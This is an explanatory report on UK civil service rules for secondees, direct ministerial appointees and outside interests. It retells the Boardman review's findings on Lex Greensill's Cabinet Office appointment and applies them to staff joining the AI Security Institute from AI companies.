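# UK civil service rules on secondments and outside interests after the Greensill affair, and their use in government AI bodies

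## How people come to work in the UK government, and which rules bind them

Greensill Capital was a London finance firm that collapsed in March 2021. Its founder, Lex Greensill, had earlier been an unpaid adviser on supply chain finance in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, while building a business in that field. In supply chain finance, a lender pays a company's suppliers early and collects from the company later. The Prime Minister asked Nigel Boardman, a City lawyer, to review the affair. Boardman's work led to tighter guidance on officials' outside interests and added to the pressure to reform the rules on jobs after government. The same rules now matter for the researchers and investors who have more recently joined the government's AI bodies from AI companies, investment firms and research nonprofits.

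A department that wants to bring in an outside expert first has to ask whether the expert will leave the outside organisation or keep a tie to it. The choice of route settles most of the rules that apply, before anyone looks at the expert's shareholdings. Someone who resigns and joins the civil service is bound by the statute and contract terms that governments wrote for civil servants. Someone who keeps the old job is bound by far fewer rules by default, and the department has to write in any others it wants. It has to do the same for an adviser who has no employment contract.

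### The routes in

Boardman's *Review into the Development and Use of Supply Chain Finance* (2021) divides most people who work in government into employees, meaning civil servants, and office holders, such as ministers and members of public bodies. Contractors belong to neither group. A secondee works for a department but remains employed by an outside organisation, the home employer. The pay arrangements for secondees in the table come from the government's guide for applicants, *Civil Service Secondments* (Civil Service Careers).

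| Route | Who employs the person | Who pays | What binds the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant, permanent or fixed-term | The Crown, through a department | The department | The Civil Service Code, terms that follow the Civil Service Management Code, the outside-interests guidance and the Business Appointment Rules |
| Secondee | The home employer | The home employer runs the payroll and the department usually reimburses it | The home employer's contract, plus the government standards that the secondment agreement brings in |
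| Direct ministerial appointee | Nobody; the person holds a role, not a job | Often nobody; sometimes the department pays expenses or a fee | An engagement letter, which should apply the Seven Principles of Public Life |
| Contractor | The contractor's own business, a firm or an agency | The department, under a commercial contract | The terms of that contract |

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. Section 12 allows the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of recruitment, to make exceptions. People appointed under an exception are civil servants while the appointment lasts, but not always on equal terms with their colleagues. For example, a Ministry of Justice notice for an internal vacancy excluded staff who had been appointed without open competition, along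 with contractors and outside secondees. Special advisers, who are ministers' political aides, are also temporary civil servants, with their own model contract and code of conduct.

Ministers use direct ministerial appointments, the least familiar route, for short advisory jobs such as leading a review or championing a subject. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees the process for many posts on public bodies, does not regulate them. Boardman recorded in 2021 that, under Cabinet Office practice, a minister should get the Prime Minister's approval before promising anyone a role. The practice also calls for a letter to the appointee, which covers much less than an employment contract. The letter should set out the work, the line of accountability and the expected length of the appointment, and stress that the appointee's private interests must not conflict with the advice.

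Departments buy contractors' services through procurement, either under an approved framework or, within legal limits, directly from one supplier. The merit principle does not apply.

These categories overlap. Crown Representatives, for example, are outsiders who each manage the government's dealings with a group of large suppliers. Boardman classed the role as that of a fee-paid contractor, but in the next paragraph called its holders directly appointed office holders. Most receive £500 a day through the payroll, and some are unpaid. A department cannot always tell a person's obligations from their job title, so it has to check the document they signed.

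### The codes and the force each one has

Few of these rules are statutory. The 2010 Act requires the government to publish a Civil Service Code, under which civil servants must act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. The Act also makes the Code part of every civil servant's terms of service, so an official who breaks it faces discipline from their employer, not prosecution.

The Civil Service Management Code is made under the same Act, but ministers address it to departments, and it sets the terms that departments must give their staff. Section 4.3 covers propriety, including private interests and outside work, and applies to individual officials through their contracts and staff handbooks. Members of the Senior Civil Service sign a Cabinet Office model contract.

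The Seven Principles of Public Life are selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. The Committee on Standards in Public Life drew them up in 1995 under Lord Nolan, and many people still call them the Nolan Principles. They apply more widely than any of the other standards but are the weakest on their own, because breaching them carries no penalty unless a contract, code or appointment letter includes them.

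An outside interest is any job, shareholding, relationship, voluntary role or past employment that could bear on an official's duties. The Cabinet Office's guidance on outside interests covers how officials should declare them and how departments should deal with any conflict. Because it is guidance, its strength depends on what a department can do when someone doesn't follow it. A department can use the terms of employment to discipline a civil servant who hides a shareholding, but it can usually do little more than end the appointment of an unpaid adviser who does the same.

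The Business Appointment Rules cover jobs that people take after leaving Crown service. They too bind people through their terms of employment, not an Act of Parliament. Departments apply the rules to most leavers. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior leavers until it closed in October 2025, and the Civil Service Commission has done so since. The rules fit secondees awkwardly, because a secondee who goes back to their home employer is returning to a job they never left.

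The Official Secrets Acts and the criminal law on protected information apply to everyone who works in government, however they were brought in, from unpaid advisers to permanent secretaries. But these laws concern disclosure and hardly address whether someone should advise on a market in which they hope to make money. The rules on that depend almost entirely on the contract of employment.

### Senior grades

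The Senior Civil Service (SCS) is the top layer of the civil service. SCS1 is a deputy director, SCS2 a director and SCS3 a director general, with permanent secretaries, the official heads of departments, above them. Government AI posts exist at all three grades. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* biography, Burnikell ran the AI Security Institute's research unit as a deputy director. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* describes a post at SCS2, and the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertisement of June 2026 offered £100,000 to £162,500. A director general for emerging technology and AI oversaw that recruitment.

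Scrutiny rises with grade. The Civil Service Commission publishes the exceptions to open competition that it approves at SCS2 and above, but not those below. When officials leave, the Commission handles applications from the most senior itself, and departments process the rest. A researcher in a junior or middle grade may know more about a company's unreleased model than any director does, but will attract less outside attention when joining and leaving.

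### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models, often before their makers release them. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release models. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, announced the present name on 14 February 2025. He told the chair of the Commons science committee that it better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

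In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT after little more than three years and split its work three ways, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Responsibility for AI moved to the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* placed the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that takes in the core of the Cabinet Office. The institute's website still listed its directors under DSIT at the end of November, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Departments collect their staff's declarations of interests and process most applications for later jobs, so a transfer changes who does the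 checking.

According to the June advertisement, the AI Security Institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) set aside £240 million within a four-year research settlement that runs to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models. A director and a chief research officer lead it as equals. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a startup founder and former government adviser, had become director and Burnikell chief strategy officer. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of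 the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Two newer bodies also draw on outsiders. The AI Taskforce, led by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, directs the government's AI strategy from the centre. The Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025, has up to £500 million in funding. DSIT said its sovereign AI fund was meant to back British firms, so there is an obvious reason to ask about an investor's outside holdings.

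The institute hires from the companies whose models it tests mostly because the skill is there. In its founding paper, DSIT observed that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. To make its own judgement, the government needed people who knew how to run such tests, and Whitehall had few. DSIT made this argument in its business case to the regulator, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute staffed by OpenAI and Google alumni.

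The Commission's account also explains how the institute hired them. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that these candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying, which open competition could hardly match. The two bodies then piloted "Class Approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people without open competition, within set limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results and later raised DSIT's allowance. Researchers hired this way become civil servants, so the full set of codes applies to them, which is an advantage over secondment. But the safeguards in the Commission's account cover speed, skill and fair selection, not conflicts of interest, which are left to the department under the ordinary guidance.

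The institute needs AI companies' cooperation to test their models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and pays less than the industry does. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days. An official who tests a former employer's model may therefore feel pressure to be lenient, both from personal interests, such as old loyalties, shares or the hope of a later job, and from the institute's need to keep its access to models. Rules on declarations can help with the personal interests, but not with the pressure to keep access, which even an official with no outside interests would feel.

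### Greensill was not a secondee

Lex Greensill was an unpaid adviser, and Boardman received advice that Greensill's first formal role "most closely approximates a direct ministerial appointment". He did not enter government by any of the routes that the institute's researchers use. No home employer lent him to the Cabinet Office or signed an agreement about what he could do there. Lessons from his case therefore do not automatically apply to secondments, and anyone who applies one has to argue for it.

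Some lessons from the Greensill affair apply easily to secondments. Boardman found that Greensill's government role gave him a platform for marketing his company to private customers, and a home employer could similarly gain contacts and standing from a secondee's time in government, whoever pays the secondee. Other lessons apply less well. Part of the problem in 2012 was that departments had very little guidance on direct appointments, whereas a secondment today comes with a written agreement, the same pre-appointment checks as for any new joiner, and a normal limit of two years.

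Secondment is a harder case than Greensill's because a secondee's tie to the home employer is in writing from the first day, and both sides expect it to outlast the posting. When Greensill first joined the Cabinet Office, he had not yet set up his company in the United Kingdom, so officials could at least say later that they had not foreseen the conflict.

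## What the Boardman review found about Lex Greensill's appointment

In April 2021, a month after Greensill Capital collapsed, MPs asked senior officials what Lex Greensill's job in government had been, and the officials could not say. Darren Tierney, the Cabinet Office's director general of propriety and ethics, had found an appointment letter and a reappointment letter but no contract, according to Civil Service World's *'Unclear' what Lex Greensill was doing in No.10, senior civil servants say*. By July, when the government published Boardman's report of the facts, Boardman had seen four appointment letters, covering January 2012 to March 2015, and many emails. Some records from the period had gone missing. Jeremy Heywood, the former Cabinet Secretary who had brought Greensill into government, had died in 2018.

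Boardman told MPs in November 2021 that people had broken "very few rules, if any", according to the transcript in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Propriety of governance in light of Greensill* (2021). For the most part, the rules were unclear or nobody had the job of applying them. The main failure was therefore a lack of controls that would have made somebody notice the conflict of interest and deal with it.

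### From Citibank to the Cabinet Office

Greensill first pitched supply chain finance to the Treasury in 2008, while he worked for Morgan Stanley, where Heywood had been a managing director until the year before. He then moved to Citigroup and ran its supply chain finance business for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In July 2011 he and his Citibank colleagues presented the product to Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, and to the Efficiency and Reform Group, the Cabinet Office team that looked for savings. They explained how the bank could provide it to the NHS and the Department for Work and Pensions.

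Greensill's contract with Citibank ended in August. By 5 October he was offering to help the same Cabinet Office team, and he asked it for a list of the government's fifty largest suppliers and for figures on each department's spending. On 15 November he attended a meeting at Number 10 as an "Adviser on Supply Chain Finance". Nine days later he left another meeting with the task of looking for uses of supply chain finance in the health and work and pensions departments, the two areas he had pitched on Citibank's behalf that summer.

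Boardman describes Greensill's move from Citibank to government as a switch from the sell side to the buy side with no interval. Officials took some care over his financial ties to the bank. They asked for a contact there who could confirm the terms on which he had left, and he declared that he no longer held its shares. But they had no rule keeping new advisers away from a former employer's business for a time. Boardman's proposed pre-appointment rule would add one.

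Citibank still had an interest in the outcome. In October 2012 the government announced a scheme to pay pharmacies early, which Citibank would run. The government did not put the contract out to tender because the bank already had a framework agreement for handling government payments. When it put the contract out to tender in 2018, Citibank offered to cut its charge from 0.50 to 0.23 percentage points above the interbank lending rate. Boardman understood that Citibank got the original work because it had brought the idea to government, and he did not find that Greensill had steered the contract to the bank.

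### Three unpaid months

A Cabinet Office board approved an exploratory project on 10 January 2012, with Greensill as its unpaid commercial adviser. His letter of appointment covered 1 January to 31 March but was dated 21 February, more than halfway through that term. The letter referred to authorisation by Maude and Ian Watmore, the permanent secretary. Neither man remembered specifically approving the appointment, and Boardman found no written authorisation. Greensill also started work before he had security clearance, and there is no record of why.

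In other respects this was the best of the four letters. Its standard section on conflicts of interest required Greensill to declare his interests, keep the declaration up to date, withdraw from any discussion in which he had a conflict, and report relevant new appointments in advance. He had no pass and no government laptop. Boardman thought the appointment was properly made, assuming a minister had approved it.

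The letter did not describe the role or set objectives, however, so officials had little to hold Greensill to when he started to go beyond what they had wanted from him. By the spring, Katharine Davidson, who ran the Efficiency and Reform Group, was uneasy about his attempts to set up deals with the departments for defence, health, and work and pensions. An official told Heywood on 1 May that, in Davidson's view, Greensill had nearly finished the job and was "now going beyond his brief".

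### A desk without a manager

By then Greensill's appointment had been over for a month, but he was still meeting contacts across government. He had written to Heywood on 27 April to ask for an extension, an email address and a pass. Davidson thought Greensill needed another sponsor. Heywood asked the Number 10 Policy Unit, but its head, Paul Kirby, refused. Kirby told Boardman that he had thought Greensill was trying to create demand for supply chain finance. As Kirby remembered it, Heywood did not accept that Greensill was seeking personal gain, because Greensill was already rich.

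At the end of May, Heywood placed Greensill in the Economic and Domestic Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit of 35 to 40 people that coordinates domestic policy and supports Cabinet committees. Clare Sumner, its acting head, believed that Heywood wanted her to give Greensill an administrative home, not to oversee his work, and assumed that someone else had settled his terms. Davidson pointed out in a progress report on 13 June that his contract had ended, but Sumner did not get a copy. When Melanie Dawes returned to lead the unit in August, she also assumed that someone else had settled his terms.

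Officials discovered in September that Greensill had no current appointment letter. The one they eventually produced is dated 26 November 2012 and runs from 1 April, almost eight months earlier. Boardman found no evidence that a minister had approved the appointment, and no minutes of the board that should have considered it during a hiring freeze. Greensill himself told Sue Gray, the head of propriety and ethics, that Heywood thought Oliver Letwin was the best choice of minister for him to report to. Letwin did not recall being consulted.

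The arrangement needed a named line manager with a duty to check the paperwork and supervise the work. In the second part of his review, Boardman recommended that every letter to a direct ministerial appointee should name one.

The lack of supervision soon affected the advice that reached the Prime Minister. On 27 June 2012 David Cameron received a memorandum, written mostly by Greensill, which proposed an event at Number 10 to promote supply chain finance to the government's biggest suppliers. It left out the Treasury's doubts about using supply chain finance in central government, and small firms' worry, recorded by Davidson's team, that large customers would use it as an excuse to pay later. The usual clearance process would have let the Treasury and Davidson's team comment on the final version, but neither had the chance. Cameron chaired the event on 23 October, and Boardman did not criticise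 him for relying on the briefing.

### The clause Greensill wrote

The November letter did not use the standard section on conflicts. Greensill confirmed to Boardman that he had drafted the replacement himself. In it, he agreed to have no private involvement with any company he dealt with officially if that company was a "Buyer" in a supply chain finance programme. The clause exempted any "bank, insurance company, pension fund, hedge fund or similar financial institution", on the grounds that these were not beneficiaries of the initiative.

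Supply chain finance involves a supplier, its customer and a financier, which pays the supplier's invoice early at a discount. "Buyer" could mean the customer, which buys the goods, but then the exemption had no obvious purpose, since financial institutions would rarely be the customer. It could also mean the financier, which buys the invoice, in which case the exemption released every party that the clause appeared to restrict. On either reading, Greensill was free to do private business with the financiers he met through his government work.

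Lex Greensill needed financiers because his company, Greensill Capital, bought invoices from suppliers, insured them against default and sold them on, generally to funds that other firms managed. Officials' business case for his post listed immediate access to pension funds, insurance companies and sovereign wealth funds as one of its benefits to government. In December 2012 Greensill asked to use a meeting room at Number 10 about twice a week, partly to see fund managers at firms such as Prudential and Standard Life. Boardman wrote that the claim that financiers were not beneficiaries "strains credulity", because a financier expects to profit from the discount.

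The Cabinet Office already had a better clause in its February letter to Greensill, but it had no check to stop an appointee from replacing the standard wording with his own. The officials who prepared the next two extensions repeated his text unchanged, and the same text appeared in the letter for Sean Hanafin, a former Citibank colleague whom Greensill had brought in as a second unpaid adviser.

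### Two new companies

Greensill had first declared his interests on 8 November 2011, at Gray's request. He reported no UK directorships and said his private companies in Australia all related to his family's farming businesses. On 19 April 2012 he set up Greensill Capital Management Company (UK) Limited, and on 2 July he set up Greensill Capital (UK) Limited, a provider of supply chain finance. No letter of appointment was in force on either date. The first letter, which required him to report new appointments in advance, had expired on 31 March.

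Greensill told Gray about the companies on 12 September and wrote that none of his outside interests conflicted with his advisory role. In a second email that day, he explained that neither company was active in the UK and that both provided services to an Australian parent he had listed the year before. Boardman thought it understandable that officials assumed the new companies were connected with farming and did not inquire further, but he found no evidence that Greensill had ever made full disclosure. Boardman told MPs that few rules had been broken, and the one possible exception he mentioned was Greensill's failure to make full disclosure.

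The system relied on Greensill to judge his own conflicts of interest. Nobody was responsible for checking what he declared, for instance by asking what Greensill Capital's business was.

Officials had better information by March 2014, when Greensill told the personnel team that a subsidiary of Greensill Capital had bought a majority stake in a bank, and a government announcement described him as the company's chief executive. Boardman concluded that Heywood and others should have realised by 2015 at the latest that Greensill was building a supply chain finance business in the UK. The 2014 documents suggest that the Cabinet Office had enough information to ask about the business a year earlier.

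### Access before clearance

Greensill had no security clearance when he joined the Secretariat in June 2012 and asked for a laptop, a BlackBerry, business cards and access to Number 10. The department's security officer approved the IT equipment under a waiver, but there is no record of why. By the end of June Greensill also had a Cabinet Office pass. He received his clearance on 18 December 2012, more than a year after he had begun attending government meetings as an adviser, and obtained a Number 10 pass that month.

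The Cabinet Office had a rule about this and applied it to Hanafin a few months later. When he complained that others had not had to wait for their access, Gray replied that he should not be working for the Cabinet Office until he had clearance. In Greensill's case, the Cabinet Office lacked a limit on waivers and a requirement to record the reason for each one. Boardman understood that, after later changes, somebody in Greensill's position could no longer get a waiver.

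Greensill's email signature described him as a senior adviser in the Prime Minister's office, and his promotional material made a similar claim. Number 10 noticed in March 2014, and an official was supposed to make him correct it, but Greensill told Boardman he did not remember anyone asking. His letter of appointment could have specified the title he was allowed to use, as Boardman later recommended for direct appointees.

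### Crown Representative

In December 2013 Greensill took a second post, as Crown Representative for supply chain finance. Bill Crothers, the government's chief commercial officer, who later joined Greensill Capital, signed the appointment letter. Greensill had no suppliers to manage, took on no new duties and did not claim the daily fee. The letter carried over his existing terms, including the conflict clause he had written.

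Crothers told Boardman that Gray had been worried about Greensill's lack of formal status and saw this post as the best answer, but Boardman could not corroborate this. The new post gave Greensill a recognised title without anyone examining his business interests. Boardman thought the conflict of interest was clear by this point and that Crothers bore some of the responsibility. A fresh declaration of interests, with a decision on it before the letter went out, would have exposed the problem.

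Internal auditors examined the Crown Representative programme as a whole in the summer of 2015, and Boardman reports no audit finding about Greensill individually. Their first draft gave the programme a "limited" assurance rating, with two high-risk findings on the design of its controls and one on their operation. The final version had a "moderate" rating and no high-risk findings on design, although the detailed findings had hardly changed. The chair of the audit committee accepted the new rating but thought it borderline.

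The remaining high-risk finding concerned conflicts of interest. The auditors judged the controls adequate on paper, but their tests found "a lack of robustness and transparency" in practice, and they warned of serious damage to the government's reputation. Senior managers were getting less assurance than the risk required. The draft also criticised recruitment by word of mouth, but the auditors softened this criticism in the final report. Over the following months the programme obtained conflict declarations from all its Crown Representatives, and by June 2016 it had carried out most of the auditors' recommendations.

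Greensill still took his own conflicts of interest to Heywood. In April 2016 he emailed Heywood that Greensill Capital had agreed to provide supply chain finance to Carillion, a large government contractor, and asked him to confirm that this was acceptable. He compared the deal to an arrangement with Vodafone about a year earlier, which he had also cleared with Heywood. He offered to stay out of any Crown Representative work on Carillion. Heywood forwarded the request to the permanent secretary and to Gray with the words "Assume this is all ok". Greensill told Boardman that the Carillion deal never went ahead.

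Greensill had named Carillion in December 2012 as one of the companies he needed to meet on the government's behalf. If "Buyer" in his clause meant the customer, the clause should have ruled the deal out, but none of the emails Boardman describes mentions the clause. Boardman wrote only that the process appeared "to be lacking structure". Somebody other than the person who had brought Greensill in should have assessed the deal in writing against the terms Greensill had signed. The exchange took place months after the audit, which suggests that better controls across the programme had not changed how officials handled its most privileged member.

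Greensill's advisory post ended on 31 March 2015. His appointment letter as Crown Representative allowed for up to two years from December 2013, but a personnel record gives the end date as 30 November 2016, a year after that limit. Boardman saw no letter ending the appointment. Nobody collected Greensill's pass or laptop, and he kept both until he returned them voluntarily in May 2021, two months after his company failed. A routine leaver's checklist would have caught this. Boardman recommended making a direct appointee's line manager responsible for cancelling clearances and recovering equipment.

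### What the review says about secondments

Boardman wrote very little about secondments. The first part of the review mentions earlier civil service plans to encourage them, then describes what had happened in 2021. In May, Civil Service HR, the central personnel function, had launched a Secondment Unit to lead work on secondments and exchanges with the private sector. It was also reviewing "alternative modes of engagement", meaning the ways people work for the civil service without being ordinary employees, for example as secondees or Crown Representatives. The aim was a coherent set of terms for all of them, with particular attention to conflicts of interest. The Cabinet Secretary, Simon Case, had also asked for a count of the directors and deputy directors on secondment from outside organisations.

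Case had explained why a count was needed in a letter of 14 May 2021, which appears in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Propriety and Ethics in Government* (2021). Departments managed and recorded their own secondments, so he could not give a total for the civil service. He knew of two secondees at director general level, one running the vaccine programme at the health department and the other responsible for financial services at the Treasury. The count he had asked for would not cover grades below deputy director, where a department might put a seconded technical specialist.

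The second part of the review made 19 recommendations, to which the government replied in Dowden's *Letter to Nigel Boardman* (2023). None is specifically about secondments. The closest is the one on direct ministerial appointments, where Boardman welcomed the work on mapping the ways people join the government and said he would expect the other routes to adopt the same safeguards as these appointments, with any necessary changes. For secondees, the safeguards would include full disclosure of interests, a named manager and the recovery of equipment when the secondment ends.

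"An unmanaged unpaid adviser" would be closer to what the review found than "unmanaged secondments". Greensill was not a secondee, and Boardman did not investigate any secondment or conclude that a department had handled one badly. At most, the evidence shows that the centre of government did not know in 2021 how many secondees it had. That gap in its records does not show whether individual departments managed their secondees well.

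### The dispute over the review

Critics attacked the first part of the review as soon as it appeared, largely because Boardman had written that the current system and the people in it "worked well". He was discussing lobbying, not Greensill's appointment. His evidence was that the government had bought very little from Greensill Capital. When the company failed, it was financing only the pharmacy scheme and offering salary advances in some NHS trusts. Officials at the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Work and Pensions had examined and rejected Greensill's earlier proposals.

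That is good evidence that departments could turn down a poor product, but weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because much of what Greensill stood to gain from his government role lay in the private sector. In *Boardman review needs to lead to change in government*, written for the Institute for Government, Durrant objected that the phrase understated how fragile the lobbying rules were. He was also troubled by how often senior officials had assumed that someone else had followed the process.

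*Government-commissioned Greensill probe dubbed ‘a whitewash’* (Dunton, 2021) reported that Labour's deputy leader, Angela Rayner, called the review a cover-up and a "whitewash". She pointed out that Boardman was a non-executive director of a government department, and said his firm had worked with the Treasury and campaigned against lobbying reform. She also argued that ministers had drawn the terms of reference narrowly to avoid a wider investigation. Boardman had stepped back from the departmental post while he carried out the review. When the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee asked about his links to the Conservatives, he said he had stood as a council candidate 35 years earlier and had left the party 20 years earlier.

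Rayner's complaint is stronger against Boardman's judgements than against his account of events. "Whitewash" is hard to apply to the report, because Boardman set out the self-drafted clause, the unexplained waiver and the missing approvals, and called Greensill's relationship with government "extraordinarily privileged". The choice of a government insider matters more when assessing Boardman's view that the civil service, not ministers, was responsible for most of what went wrong.

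That view was most damaging to Heywood, who had died and could not respond. His widow, Suzanne Heywood, said that Boardman had at first refused to let anyone represent her husband because he would hear only from eyewitnesses. She called it a "travesty of a process", according to Dunton. Slocock (2021), a former senior official who had worked with Heywood, argued in *The Greensill review's treatment of Jeremy Heywood is blatantly unfair* that Boardman should have judged Lady Heywood's evidence on its merits, since she said it showed that her husband was carrying out ministers' wishes. Slocock also cited Maude's evidence to MPs that he must have approved the appointment, to avoid "a fight" with Heywood. If so, a minister approved it, but under pressure from an official.

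Boardman told the committee that his terms of reference pointed him to people with first-hand knowledge, but that he changed his mind about involving Lady Heywood when he saw how prominent her husband was in the events. He then gave her the papers her husband would have received, interviewed her with her lawyers present and changed the report in response to some of her comments. He confirmed that he had involved her only after she threatened legal action. When one MP suggested that the affair revealed more about Whitehall's procedures than about Heywood's conduct, Boardman agreed and added that it raised the question of how open Greensill had been.

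Heywood could not give evidence to the review, which leaves real doubt about what he knew and when. Boardman acknowledged this doubt in places, and reached no conclusion on whether Kirby had warned Heywood of a conflict in 2012. The evidence that controls were missing is much stronger, because it comes mainly from dated letters, emails and company records.

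## Setting up a secondment into the civil service

A secondment should come with most of the paperwork that Greensill's appointment lacked. Before the secondee starts, the department should have a written case for the post, an exception from open competition, completed security checks, a named manager and a signed agreement with the home employer. The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, a model policy with template contracts, guides managers through these steps. The public version carries a 2020 copyright date, so some departments may now use later wording. The Welsh Government's *Secondment Policy* (2025) is more detailed. It is a fair comparison because Welsh Government officials belong to the same civil service and have the same recruitment regulator.

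### The business case and the two-year exception

Under the model policy, an inward secondment counts as external recruitment, even if the department pays nothing for it. The manager needs the same internal approval as for any outside hire and must explain how the department and the wider civil service would benefit. Some secondments also need approval from the Civil Service Commission, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury or both, according to Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme hosting a secondee*.

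The model policy includes a business case form, but only for civil servants going out on secondment. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) is a better guide for people coming in. The Commission expects a department to explain why the exception fits, why it could not run a competition, how it found the person, why the appointment should last as long as proposed and who will do the job afterwards. It also expects "sufficiently thorough conflict of interest consideration", which means checking the secondee's ties before offering the post.

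The legal requirement to appoint on merit after open competition also covers secondments, so each one needs an exception. Exception 3 in the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* allows departments to bring in secondees for up to two years. It is still one of the ten exceptions on the Commission's *Exceptions* page, updated in August 2026.

A department can often use Exception 3 without outside approval. It needs the Commission's prior approval if the secondment will last more than two years, or if the person has had another secondment or fixed-term appointment by exception in the previous 12 months. It also needs prior approval for any post at SCS2 or above, and for any secondee whose salary reaches the SCS2 minimum, which was £88,000 in 2018. The salary test applies whoever pays, so a middle-ranking post can require approval because the person filling it earns a private-sector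 salary.

A department can approve a secondment of up to two years alone, but a longer one needs the Civil Service Commission's approval. The Commission's *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists a 30-month extension for a seconded Cabinet Office director. Its *November 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists a 60-month secondment for the chief medical and scientific officer of the medicines regulator, who had been chosen through open competition. The Welsh Government caps its own secondments at four years, including extensions.

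### Checks before the first day

A secondee goes through the same pre-appointment checks as a permanent recruit, except that under the model policy the civil service nationality rules do not apply as long as the outside organisation still employs the secondee. The Welsh Government applies the nationality rules anyway. The basic check, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. Posts with access to sensitive material also need security vetting.

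These checks would not show that a secondee's home employer is bidding for the department's work, or that the secondee owns shares in that employer. The department has to find that out from a declaration of interests, which some programmes request with the application.

The Welsh procedure makes it harder for anyone to get early access, as Greensill did. The line manager arranges IT equipment only after the recruitment team has confirmed a start date, and the start date has to move if the signed agreement has not arrived.

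### What the agreement contains

The department, the home employer and the secondee all sign the agreement. In May 2021 Simon Case, then Cabinet Secretary, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the agreement should bar the secondee from working for the home employer during the secondment. He said it should also set out how the parties will manage conflicts of interest, including when the secondment ends.

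The template follows this closely. It has spaces for the post, its purpose, the dates and the reporting manager. The secondee may not work for the home employer, apart from listed exceptions such as training or a small amount of handover work. Anyone who learns of an actual or potential conflict must tell the other parties in writing, and if the parties cannot manage the conflict, the secondment must end.

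The secondee also agrees to follow the Civil Service Code, the Official Secrets Acts and the department's rules on conduct, confidentiality and security. The department attaches the policies that matter most for the post, such as those on declaring interests, accepting hospitality or dealing in shares. If the home employer has a stricter rule, the secondee must follow that too.

The Civil Service's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024), still in circulation in 2026, lists similar obligations for technologists who join government for six to twelve months, mostly at deputy director level or the grade below. They must follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, the Civil Service Code, the Civil Service Management Code, the Business Appointment Rules and the Official Secrets Act. Secondees in senior posts confirm every year that their declarations of interests are up to date, even if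 they have nothing to declare.

### Why the agreement matters more for a secondee

Official documents differ on a secondee's status. Case wrote that the government treats secondees as civil servants, and the Commission stated in its 2024 review that everyone appointed by exception is a civil servant and bound by the Code. But under the template, the secondee does not become the department's employee, so the department has to rely on the agreement to enforce the Code and its own rules.

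The template secondment agreement leaves discipline to the home employer. If a secondee breaks the rules, the department informs the employer and can end the secondment, immediately if the misconduct is serious. The department cannot give a formal warning, demote the secondee or dismiss them from their job.

This arrangement works well enough for problems such as rudeness to colleagues or missed deadlines, but badly when the misconduct benefits the home employer. If a secondee passed a department's plans to the company that employs them, the company would be responsible for disciplining them for something that had benefited it. The department could sue for breach of contract, and prosecutors could act if the secondee had broken the Official Secrets Acts, but these are not routine ways to manage staff.

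The home employer also still runs the secondee's performance reviews and decides their pay rises and bonuses, with comments from the department. A secondee who advises against the home employer's interests therefore risks their own career. An agreement cannot remove that pressure, so it is safer to keep the secondee away from work that affects the employer.

Under the model policy, the parties normally use the home employer's form of agreement, though the department may suggest its own template if the employer is willing. The policy allows this "as long as the department's interests are represented". A further weakness is that it does not specify who should check this, the same gap that let Greensill write his own conflict clause. The Welsh Government requires its own agreement for people coming in. A central team reviews and signs each agreement, and takes legal advice on any change that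 materially alters the government's responsibilities. The Welsh rule is better, and it requires little from a department beyond some negotiating time.

The Cabinet Office also has a Secondments Playbook, but little about it is public. A ministerial answer in StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* says the government has told all departments to make secondments a key part of their staffing plans. It also mentions "a number of guidance products" for managers and secondees, but does not name the playbook or describe its rules. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the weaker parts of the model policy still apply.

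### Pay, confidentiality and equipment

The secondee stays on the home employer's payroll, and the employer invoices the department monthly or quarterly. Under the template, the department pays a fixed sum for basic salary and pension contributions, plus VAT where it applies, because in tax terms the department is buying a service. It also covers work expenses but does not normally contribute to bonuses. Civil Service Careers describes an arrangement that also covers national insurance and other contractual entitlements, so the details depend on negotiation.

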